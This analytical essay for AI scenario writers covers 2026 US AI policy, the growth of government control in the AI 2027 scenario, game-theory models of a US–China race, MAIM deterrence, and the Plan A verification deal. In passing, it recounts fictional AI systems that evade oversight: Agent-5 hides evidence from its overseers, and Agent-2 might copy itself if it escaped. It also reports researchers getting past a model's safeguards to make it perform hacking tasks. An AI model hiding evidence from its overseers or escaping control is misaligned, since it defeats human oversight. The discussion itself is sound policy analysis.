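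Something similar happened in Washington in May 2026, over a much smaller proposal. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, recount how the White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity. The draft would have set up a voluntary system for showing the government new models before release, with a 90-day window, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks had telephoned the president that morning, reportedly to pass on fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead.

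Trump signed a version on 2 June, with a window of up to 30 days. Fear for the industry had delayed the rules by less than two weeks, and it didn't prevent a far harsher intervention ten days after the signing, when his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in late May that without an orderly process, a White House under pressure would improvise and overreach. A scenario can therefore have a president who sincerely dislikes regulation and still takes drastic action against a company.

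### How control grows in AI 2027

Between the Agent-2 briefing and the Oversight Committee, the AI Futures Project has the American government tighten its control of OpenBrain in four stages.

1. **February 2027:** A staffer's memo gives the President options from business as usual to full nationalisation, and he chooses only to tighten the Defense Department's existing contract with the company.
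2. **May:** The contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views and employees sympathetic to AI safety lose their roles or their jobs.
3. **August:** The White House orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further and has its employees wiretapped. The contingency plan to hand rivals' datacentres to OpenBrain relies on the Defense Production Act.
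4. **October:** The government creates the Oversight Committee by expanding the contract again. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest.

The first three stages belong to the security-contract step, although the plan to seize datacentres would mean taking property from OpenBrain's rivals. The committee is a form of joint management. The government never takes ownership of OpenBrain, and it never introduces licensing, which would have made little difference because OpenBrain keeps its best systems in-house. The government gains almost all its new powers by changing contracts, so the President needs no new law. OpenBrain cooperates because only the executive branch can stop it.

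This is a believable way for control to grow, but more control doesn't always leave the government better informed. The May clearances push out safety sympathisers because they might become whistleblowers, and the public later learns about Agent-4 only through a whistleblower. In the race ending, the committee has formal authority over OpenBrain's systems, but Agent-5 works out what evidence would make its members stop and ensures that they never see it. A scenario should therefore separate the government's legal power over a company from its ability to find out what the company's systems are doing.

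### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The first big dispute of 2026 was over how the military could use AI models. Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In a February statement, Anthropic said the Pentagon would work only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to agree. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to use its software anyway under the Defense Production Act. The threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too risky to use and the second that it was too useful to give up.

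If the government had carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, it would have imposed the terms of a security contract on Anthropic against the company's will. *Fortune* described the threat as a possible "soft nationalization" of Anthropic's production. It was unclear whether the Act allowed this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argued that the answer depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the law's ambiguities could favor either side.

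The government carried out its other threat. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth named the company a supply-chain risk, with a six-month transition period (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*). Amodei said that the formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, applied only to customers' use of Claude directly in Defense Department contracts, and that the company would go to court. The government had punished Anthropic but given up its influence as a customer, so it ended up lower on the scale of control than it started.

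OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic. AI 2027 has nothing like this. In it, the government and the leading company are wary partners who need each other, and their contract only grows. Scenario writers should consider a story in which the state falls out with one of the best developers and takes its business to a rival.

### The order to withdraw two models

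The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, belongs to the first step of the scale. Trump directed the National Security Agency to set a classified threshold for hacking ability, above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Section 3(c) repeats the draft's statement that the order creates no licensing requirement. An article in Just Security pointed out that a voluntary system can't bind a developer who doesn't want to take part.

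On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a different power, sending Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreigner could use the publicly available Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The rule applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

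The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform hacking tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do the same tasks, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders backed the company in an open letter. Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

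Lutnick's legal argument was new in two ways, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department appeared to treat an AI model itself as controlled technology, while earlier rules had covered only weights or source code. It also treated remote access to a model as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software generally wasn't one. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power.

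Few people had to agree to the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law didn't require them to. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The company restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations.

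For those 19 days the government was at the licensing step, and its order also affected staffing because it covered foreign employees. The private agreement gave officials a continuing role after the emergency. In a scenario, the government may get what it wants from the company before a judge decides whether to block a doubtful order.

### A voluntary framework with licensing in practice

One shutdown isn't enough to show that a licensing system exists, and Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon made its case a poor test of how officials would treat other companies. OpenAI's next release was a better test. On 26 June the company announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, offered it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned open access. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration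 had approved a broad launch. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took the delay as a sign that the new policy applied to the whole industry.

The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. By October, Conner (2026) was describing the result as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal journal *Lawfare*. Outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether American companies could share their models with other governments. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues more fully that no single step created a licence, but a company that had watched Anthropic lose its products could hardly treat the government's next request as optional.

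That argument is convincing about OpenAI's choice in June. It doesn't show that the system would hold against a company willing to refuse and sue, because neither company did so. According to another article in Just Security, courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that Congress hadn't backed. The practical licence depends on companies' fear of what officials might do, so a court defeat or a change of president could weaken it.

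| Event in 2026 | Step reached | Decision affected |
|---|---|---|
| February: threat to use the Defense Production Act | Forced security contract, threatened but not carried out | Military use |
| 2 June: executive order | Voluntary agreement | None taken from companies |
| 12 June to 1 July: withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Licensing | Release, and foreign employees' access |
| 26 June to 8 July: limited launch of GPT-5.6 | Voluntary in form, licensing in practice | Release |
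| August onwards: unpublished framework | Voluntary in form, licensing in practice | Release |

The government in *AI 2027* first gains control over security and staff, and barely deals with release. The real government started with release, eight months before the fictional President tightens his contract, because its immediate worry was a hacking tool that the public could already use. The events in the table gave officials no say over training and no seat on a management committee. They also left a gap that matters in most scenarios. The June order covers the 30 days before a planned release to partners, but a company that uses a model only internally may never plan such a release.

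### Control by one government or a few companies

Government control creates its own danger, because it can put a very powerful technology in the hands of one president. The Center for American Progress warns that under a secret licensing system, for example, officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. They could also hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to what a model tells its users as a condition of release. These cases are hypothetical, but the shutdown showed how hard such abuse would be to detect. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it difficult to tell whether officials had acted out of concern for safety or to crush a company they disliked.

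Aschenbrenner replies that private control also concentrates power, with fewer safeguards. He thinks it quite plausible that the chief executive of a private company with superintelligence could overthrow the government. Governments, by contrast, have been restrained for centuries by constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders. He also argues that spreading superintelligence across several companies would not make it safer, just as giving several companies their own nuclear arsenals would not make nuclear weapons safer.

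Aschenbrenner's argument against company control is stronger than his argument for state control. He notes that a chief executive planning a coup wouldn't need employees' cooperation, because AI systems would have replaced most of them. A president whose AI systems had replaced officers and civil servants wouldn't need their cooperation either. Generals can refuse illegal orders only while the president still needs them, so the safeguard he relies on gets weaker as AI improves. He partly recognises the problem of secrecy. He points out that Congress and even the vice president knew nothing of the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials.

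Government intervention does not necessarily reduce companies' power. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in August 2026, warns that a new regulator could end up concentrating power in a few firms. In *AI 2027*, seizing the trailing companies' datacentres would leave OpenBrain with half the world's computing power and far fewer domestic rivals, and a committee of ten would supervise it.

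The number of people who can block a government's decisions therefore matters as much to a scenario writer as how much control the government takes. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let presidents restrict dangerous models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Under those limits, a government could stop a release as quickly as Lutnick did in June, but it would have to explain its decision, and a judge or Congress could reverse it. Without them, the same licence could help a president stay in power.

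## Deciding how rival states treat each other

American politicians who opposed AI regulation in 2026 often cited the rivalry with China. Most scenario writers choose one of three models of where that rivalry leads. In a race, each country builds stronger AI as fast as it can. Under a mutual threat of sabotage, each holds back because the other could wreck its project. In an agreement, both limit what they build and check on each other.

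### When racing is the best reply

A payoff table shows why two countries might race even though both would do better by holding back. Suppose a country gets 10 points if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. If both race, each gets 3, because the race is expensive and neither gains a clear lead. If both hold back, each gets 6. The numbers are invented, but they show what would have to change for a country to choose differently. The American score comes first in each cell.

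| | No fear of losing control, no inspections | Both expect a 40% chance of losing control | Inspectors catch 90% of cheats in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| **Only the US races** | 10, 0 | 2, −4 | 3.7, 2.7 |
| **Only China races** | 0, 10 | −4, 2 | 2.7, 3.7 |
| **Both race** | 3, 3 | −2.2, −2.2 | 3, 3 |

A country's best reply is the choice that earns it most, given what its rival does. With no fear and no inspections, the United States gets 10 instead of 6 by racing if China holds back, and 3 instead of 0 if China races. Racing is therefore its best reply either way, and the same is true for China. So both race and each gets 3, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

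The middle column adds a 40 percent chance that any race ends in a loss of control, which takes 10 points from both countries no matter whose AI escapes. A country that races alone now expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so it does better to hold back if its rival does. With these scores, that is true for any risk above 20 percent. But if the rival races, joining in gives −2.2 and holding back gives −4. The risk therefore removes the incentive to break a deal, but doesn't make it safe to hold back alone. If a second racer raised the risk from 40 percent to more than 54 percent, holding back would be the best choice whatever the rival did.

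Each government acts on its own estimate of the risk. If the United States expects a 40 percent chance of disaster and China expects 5 percent, China still scores 9 by racing alone, and will race. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the two governments see the risk differently. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, he said Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side. He expects American leaders to take that risk more seriously but to be less willing to make a deal, because they are ahead.

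In the last column, the governments no longer fear disaster, but inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a country that races in time for the other to start racing too. Cheating is then worth an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.7 points, less than the 6 points for keeping the deal. For keeping the deal to be the better choice, the inspectors would need to catch cheating at least 57 percent of the time. If both governments also saw a 10 percent risk of disaster, which is too little to deter them by itself, a 32 percent detection rate would be enough. A writer can therefore make an agreement believable by giving the governments a strong fear of disaster, good inspections, or a moderate amount of both.

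In all three columns, a government does best by racing if its rival is racing. Two governments that are already racing will not make a deal just because both would prefer one, so the story has to include something that makes them stop together.

### How the race builds up in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, each government responds to the other's last move, though neither sets out to start a crisis. By mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its best company is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese leader, who had distrusted software companies, gives in to the hawks in the Party and begins to nationalise AI research. DeepCent's group can soon use almost half of the country's AI computing power, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to a giant secure site at a nuclear power plant. Some officials talk about blockading or invading Taiwan, where most of the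 best chips come from.

Centralisation gives China more computing power but not better algorithms, so its intelligence agencies prepare to steal OpenBrain's model weights. They expect to succeed only once, so stealing Agent-1 now would lose them the chance to take a better model later, though OpenBrain may improve its security in the meantime. They wait, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027. The American cyberattacks that follow do little damage, because China has by then moved 40 percent of its computing power to the secure site and cut the site off from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. Later approaches about arms control fail, and the two countries are still racing when the Oversight Committee votes.

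The sequence is believable because each move gives the other side a reason for its next one. But it depends on Chinese leaders changing their minds, and observers disagree about how those leaders see AGI. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that AGI is already a top priority for the Party, which wants to close the gap with American firms and keep AGI under its own control. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from the summer of 2026, questions whether China is losing or thinks it is. It estimates the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else that an AI-driven economy would need. If China is confident of its position, it might see no reason to steal anything or sign an agreement.

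AI companies also promote the idea of a race. In May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 and argued that the United States must stay ahead of China, according to ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028*. Anthropic would benefit from policies that favour American developers, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. For a scenario writer, it matters more that officials listen to such companies. A president whose advisers all say the country is in a race will probably act as if it is, even if the Chinese government has other priorities.

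### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a different model, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It was written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. In this model, a state that comes close to superintelligence endangers its rivals because it could lose control of the AI, which would threaten everyone, or keep control and gain power over them. The rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They can start with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks on datacentres, and bomb them as a last resort. A state that expects this response has little to gain from trying to build superintelligence.

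In the payoff table, the threat of sabotage lowers the value of racing alone. Suppose successful sabotage leaves both countries with 2 points. If it works more than half the time, racing alone is worth less than 6. The threat is also credible, because a country about to lose prefers 2 points to 0. If sabotage started a war that left the saboteur below 0, the saboteur would do better to accept defeat, and its rival could ignore the threat.

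Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) mainly as a description of the current situation. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because they think China would notice it and try to disable it. This directly challenges Aschenbrenner's forecast, in which a government project makes the country safer. To keep the standoff stable, they suggest that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build datacentres far from cities, and allow some inspection.

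The comparison with nuclear weapons is flawed, partly because nuclear deterrence punishes an attack that both sides can see. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* discusses a related proposal and points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas a dangerous step in AI research might be visible only to experts who disagree about what it means. A government could strike too late or attack a harmless project. Supporters of MAIM can reply that frontier AI needs huge datacentres and that companies are bad at keeping secrets. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report based on interviews with former intelligence operatives and others, supports the second point. It found the American AI supply chain highly exposed to spying and disruption, partly because it relies on China for key datacentre components.

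The two sides may not be equally exposed. In *AI 2027*, China can steal from OpenBrain, but American hackers can't do much to DeepCent. If only one country can carry out the threat, they don't both have a reason to hold back, and the standoff turns back into a race.

Speed is another difficulty, because if an intelligence explosion takes only a few weeks, a government that waits for proof may act too late. Governments would have to act earlier on weaker evidence, which makes false alarms more likely. *Superintelligence Strategy* partly answers this by setting out a range of responses, so that an unsure government can begin with a small, covert one. But small acts of sabotage only delay a project, and researchers remember what they have learned. The standoff also depends on the awkward intermediate level of security that Barnett and Scher describe. A standoff based on threats of sabotage is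 more plausible as a phase of a few years that pushes both sides towards talks than as an arrangement that lasts for decades.

### What the two countries agree to in Plan A

*AI 2040* contains the most detailed account of an agreement. In the story, an American president proposes a joint system of AI regulation to China, and the two countries reach a deal in 2029, a year before companies would have fully automated AI research. They stop development for about six months while they set up inspections, then continue at a controlled pace. Later in the 2030s they stop again, when AI systems are about as good as the best human experts, and wait for better safety methods before going on to superintelligence in 2040. *AI 2040* gives this plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

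Kokotajlo summarised the plan for 80,000 Hours as four principles:

1. Buy time by banning rapid intelligence explosions.
2. Make AI research completely transparent.
3. Spread AI widely, so that several companies in several countries can reach the frontier.
4. Keep progress reversible, so that a broken deal doesn't leave the world in a faster race than before.

He thinks the first two mostly produce the third, since companies catch up more easily when the leader moves slowly and publishes its methods.

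The deal assumes that neither side trusts the other, so it begins with computer chips, which are easier to count than ideas. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) explains that the two governments first take joint control of new chips, which is possible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. They then find the existing chips through customer records and by looking for datacentres, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Finally, they move the chips to licensed sites that the other country's auditors can visit. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. Kokotajlo puts the initial cost of the monitoring equipment at less than $10 billion, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new datacentre.

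*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) supports part of this. It concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in datacentres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install monitoring hardware and build a shared datacentre that both sides trust, where they could check each other's work without exposing private data. Some other kinds of AI activity would be harder to verify.

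Open research is the more unusual part of the plan. Companies would have to publish how they design and train their systems, along with running logs of activity in their research datacentres. Conversations with customers would stay private. Kokotajlo argued for this against co-authors who thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. An auditor who visits once a month leaves the company a month to cheat, and might mistake dangerous work for safety research. If the logs are public, rival companies and foreign governments, which have a strong incentive to check them, can spot a problem at once.

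A reader in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion suggested letting the two governments watch each other's laboratories without publishing anything. Another replied that both governments would then know about any very efficient method of building superintelligence, and either could use it in secret. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, companies would still not publish model weights, partly because a hidden project could use them as a starting point. In the story's default forecast, AI goes from outperforming top experts to superintelligence in only two months.

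The AI Futures Project worked through a case in which China uses hidden chips to build a secret datacentre under a hydroelectric power station. It gives the hidden project less than a 10 percent chance of both escaping notice and making fast enough progress with very few chips. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the big companies to get there in a few months without a deal. A reader of the group's blog raised the better objection that China could sign the agreement, run a hidden project and benefit even if the project failed, because the agreement would have slowed the United States down.

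Each country would keep its own regulators. In an example set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job, which American experts think would make safety tests useless. The President phones Xi Jinping, and after they bargain and shout, Xi agrees to ban the method if the United States does too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is hardly a procedure. Governments sign agreements partly to avoid settling each dispute by raw power, and the critic asks whether the plan is to hold a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". An AI Futures Project author answered that the team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and thought that even this loose arrangement would be better than none.

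### Destroying computing power if the deal fails

Under Plan A, companies keep building datacentres during the slowdown. Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that this is dangerous because the extra computing power would speed up an intelligence explosion if the deal collapsed. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On that estimate, an explosion would run about 25 times faster in 2033 than in 2030, and about 600 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

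The plan proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which Mowshowitz describes as a version of MAIM. The United States and China would each get the means to destroy the other's new datacentres. New chips would work only while they kept receiving coded messages from the rival country. The United States would also build its new datacentres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could seize the other's sites, though the operators of those sites would presumably wreck the chips first. Kokotajlo hopes that this would be less likely to start a war than missiles aimed at Virginia. He would accept any willing host in place of Canada.

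Davidson doubts that a government would destroy its rival's datacentres for breaking the deal. If the United States broke it, China could destroy the American datacentres and lose its own, or keep its datacentres and join the race. It might also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the Americans from rebuilding quickly, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson argues that fear of retaliation, which deterred first strikes in the Cold War, would here deter a country from punishing a cheat, though the plan depends on that punishment.

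Kokotajlo accepts the cost would be enormous, and wants it to be, so that nobody destroys a datacentre over a trade dispute. He expects governments to use the threat only against something that frightens them more than economic ruin. If they let a rival go ahead, they must have judged the danger tolerable. He admits they could judge wrongly, but thinks several years of slower, public research would leave them better informed than they are now.

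The threat of destroying chips deters only a government that believes its rival is truly afraid, so it can't replace the shared fear in the middle column of the payoff table. It could also create new risks if one government is more afraid than the other. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that a country whose economy depended less on AI could gain by destroying everyone's chips.

Davidson would rather freeze the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly, which would leave less computing power for a sudden race. Kokotajlo called this a "very reasonable alternative". He prefers his own version because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and plentiful computing power would let companies use AI designs that are less efficient but easier to understand. Both plans need a deal with China, and Davidson supports the general idea of Plan A.

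### Precedents for an agreement

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the usual precedent for cooperation between enemies. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and countries without them promised not to build any. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that an AI agreement would be similar in that a leading power would restrain itself to get a deal, but he gave two differences. Nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on their owners, whereas he thinks AI systems built in a race probably would. And a president can't use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator at home, but might use superintelligence to do so.

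Both differences should make countries more willing to limit AI than they were to limit nuclear weapons, if their leaders share Kokotajlo's view of the danger. But a deal on AI is harder in another respect, because the two leading countries would have to stop themselves under Plan A, whereas the treaty let the nuclear powers keep their weapons and asked other countries to go without.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 came closer to that. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and would not give up its veto. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

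In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied this history for lessons about AI. They found that even radical plans for international control can win broad support when a technology is extremely dangerous, but that the support can be weak or cynical. Secrecy probably made cooperation harder. Plan A avoids some of the Baruch Plan's difficulties, because it has no international owner and both countries open their datacentres at the same time. They would still have to agree on who gives up what, and when. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb in 1946 and had good reason to expect to catch up without a deal. China might reason the same way if it were confident of catching up.

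Later treaties show how long an agreement might last. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear arms held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project uses this record to argue against a complete shutdown, which it calls Plan S. It argues that if any deal is likely to end, the world should use the time while it lasts to learn how to build AI safely.

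Kokotajlo prefers a comparison with the Second World War. The United States and the Soviet Union were nearly enemies until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and then their staffs were in constant contact about supplies and military plans. They still didn't trust each other, and Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project throughout. He expects a deal on AI to look more like this, with hundreds of officials on each side talking every day, than like a treaty that leaders sign before going home.

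The alliance against Germany is a good example of how rivals can work together without trust, but a weaker guide to how they would start. Kokotajlo says that the alliance was "extremely not on the table" before the invasion. Germany was a visible enemy that attacked first, while AI systems are products that both countries want, and officials disagree about whether the systems are dangerous at all. The alliance also broke up soon after Germany's defeat, whereas Plan A has to last for more than ten years.

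### Borrowed strengths and selective optimism

In July 2026, the writer Dave Friedman argued in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A works only because each country acquires the other's strengths. In the plan, the American government can suddenly direct private companies and move datacentres as the Chinese government can, even though Congress, the courts and the states all have a say. The Chinese government becomes as open to independent auditors as an American one might be. Friedman thinks a state can be good at one task and bad at another, so a government that builds power plants quickly may still be bad at telling the truth about military research.

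He also thinks the two countries may have no deal that both would accept. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, so China might sign it, but Washington might refuse for the same reason. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. Inspections can show whether a country is keeping its promises, but they don't give it a reason to keep them. And Chinese leaders could understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that the Party controls. In the payoff table, holding back would then be worth less than 6 to one of the players, perhaps less than racing.

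Kokotajlo partly answers this in his interview. He agrees that giving up the lead in algorithms is a serious concession, but in the story the United States locks in its advantage in computing power, and negotiators could adjust the terms further. He also thinks people underestimate how fast governments can change, and gives the June order against Anthropic as an example. The order shows that an American government can act quickly against a company, but it has no bearing on whether China would let foreign auditors into its datacentres, which is the harder half of Friedman's objection.

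Friedman would start smaller, with crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific dangers and limited visits to civilian datacentres, and would treat Plan A as a distant possibility. This approach is more plausible, but it may be too slow if Kokotajlo is right that AI research could be fully automated by the end of 2028.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts of Plan A, made a different complaint in his essay "Selective Optimism". As Mowshowitz summarises it, Ngo sees the scenario as an optimistic forecast in which readers can't tell the writers' recommendations from what they included for realism. Thomas Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that sorts the assumptions. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he felt "a bit bad" about the confusion, but he kept to the rule that everything except the main recommendations is a prediction.

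That rule doesn't settle every case. In the story, Americans receive a larger payment from AI profits than foreigners. Kokotajlo recommends some payment to everyone, predicts that Americans would get more, and would prefer equal shares in the long run. The wisdom of the countries overseeing AI is even harder to classify. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether their good decisions are a forecast or a hope, which matters because the story's ending depends on them.

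Ngo also questioned whether the rivalry with China would drive events as much as domestic politics. Mowshowitz thinks Washington would dismiss a scenario without a race, but Kokotajlo largely agreed with Ngo. He now wishes the story had the United States regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. For instance, the government could limit research and training to 20 percent of a company's computing power, down from perhaps half today. He guesses this would slow AI progress by 25 to 50 percent. He argues that China would slow down too, because Chinese developers rely heavily on published, leaked or stolen American ideas.

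If he is right about that, the payoff table overstates how much a country loses by holding back alone, because it assumes that a rival can race just as fast whatever that country does. If China had to make its own discoveries, it would race more slowly, and the American government could show it was serious without giving up much of its lead.

### What the United States and China said in 2026

AI was on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The day before, Singer (2026) wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that the administration was right to put it there. The two governments have a dialogue on AI, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants them to use it to write guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare verification methods. Unofficial contacts began earlier, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS)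 has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since 2019.

At a world AI forum in 2026, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for a global framework based on consensus, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). An earlier edition of the memo records that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in 2025 against "reckless competition" between countries. MIRI wants an international halt to dangerous AI work and collected these statements to show that China might cooperate, so they aren't a balanced sample. Even so, they make it harder to justify a scenario in which the Chinese government is unaware of the risk.

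Talking about safety demands less of a state than opening its datacentres to inspectors. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) reported that China refused to discuss the size of its nuclear stockpile, which blocks the kind of broad nuclear agreement Trump has said he wants. Plan A begins with each country declaring where its AI chips are. China might be more open about chips, since they are commercial goods and harder to hide than warheads, but its record on nuclear weapons is a reason for doubt. Kokotajlo also worries that smuggling has left Beijing unsure where some of its own chips are, in which case it couldn't prove its good faith even if it wanted to. He thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or drop them.

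The existing dialogue and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen in November are much closer to the small first steps Friedman recommends than to Plan A. A writer whose scenario includes a full agreement in 2029 has about three years to get from a dialogue to foreign auditors inside datacentres, and needs an event that frightens both governments at the same time.

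## Deciding what AI companies do with their strongest systems

Governments can react only to AI systems they know about, and the company that builds a system knows about it first. A scenario writer therefore has to decide what a company does in the months when only its own staff have used its best model. The company can sell the model or keep it for internal use, disclose the model's capabilities or stay silent, spend more or less on safety, slow development or continue, and brief officials fully or selectively.

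### How AI 2027 sets these choices

In 2027, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. The table shows what it does that year and what it stands to gain.

| Choice | OpenBrain's decision | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Release or internal use | Keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 and sells a cheaper version | Faster research, with less computing power going to customers |
| Openness or secrecy | Tells only a small group what Agent-2 can do | Rivals learn less, and the public has less to object to |
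| Spending on safety | About 3 percent of its computing power | More computing power for research |
| Slowing down | Carries on until a committee that includes officials votes | DeepCent is two months behind |
| Telling the government | Briefs the White House early | Only the executive branch can stop it |

OpenBrain sells its best systems at first. In early 2026 it releases Agent-1 after several competing products, one of them free to download, catch up with its previous public model. In January 2027 it decides not to release Agent-2, which can triple the pace of research on algorithms. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, and OpenBrain says it is withholding the model because it is dangerous. The AI Futures Project adds that the company really wants to concentrate on its own research.

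OpenBrain could withhold Agent-2 out of either caution or ambition, so an outsider can't tell its motive from that decision. If it were mainly afraid of the model, it would also limit what its own staff did with it, but by March it is running three huge datacentres full of copies.

In July the trailing companies launch systems close to the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January. Seeing that they are losing, they ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but it already has the President's support. OpenBrain responds to the rival launches by announcing that it has achieved AGI and selling Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-3 and is still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. Outside evaluators get this weaker model only a week before its release. One of them retrains it on public biological data and finds that it can guide amateurs through designing a bioweapon.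 OpenBrain sells it anyway, because customers can't retrain it or easily get round its safeguards while it runs on the company's own servers.

By September OpenBrain's safety team wants to go back from Agent-4 to Agent-3. Company leaders are interested but fear losing the lead to China. When the dispute reaches the Oversight Committee, the chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes extra safety training and monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed. By then a whistleblower has leaked the safety team's memo, so the disagreement among employees has broken the company's secrecy.

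### What a narrow lead does to the incentive to pause

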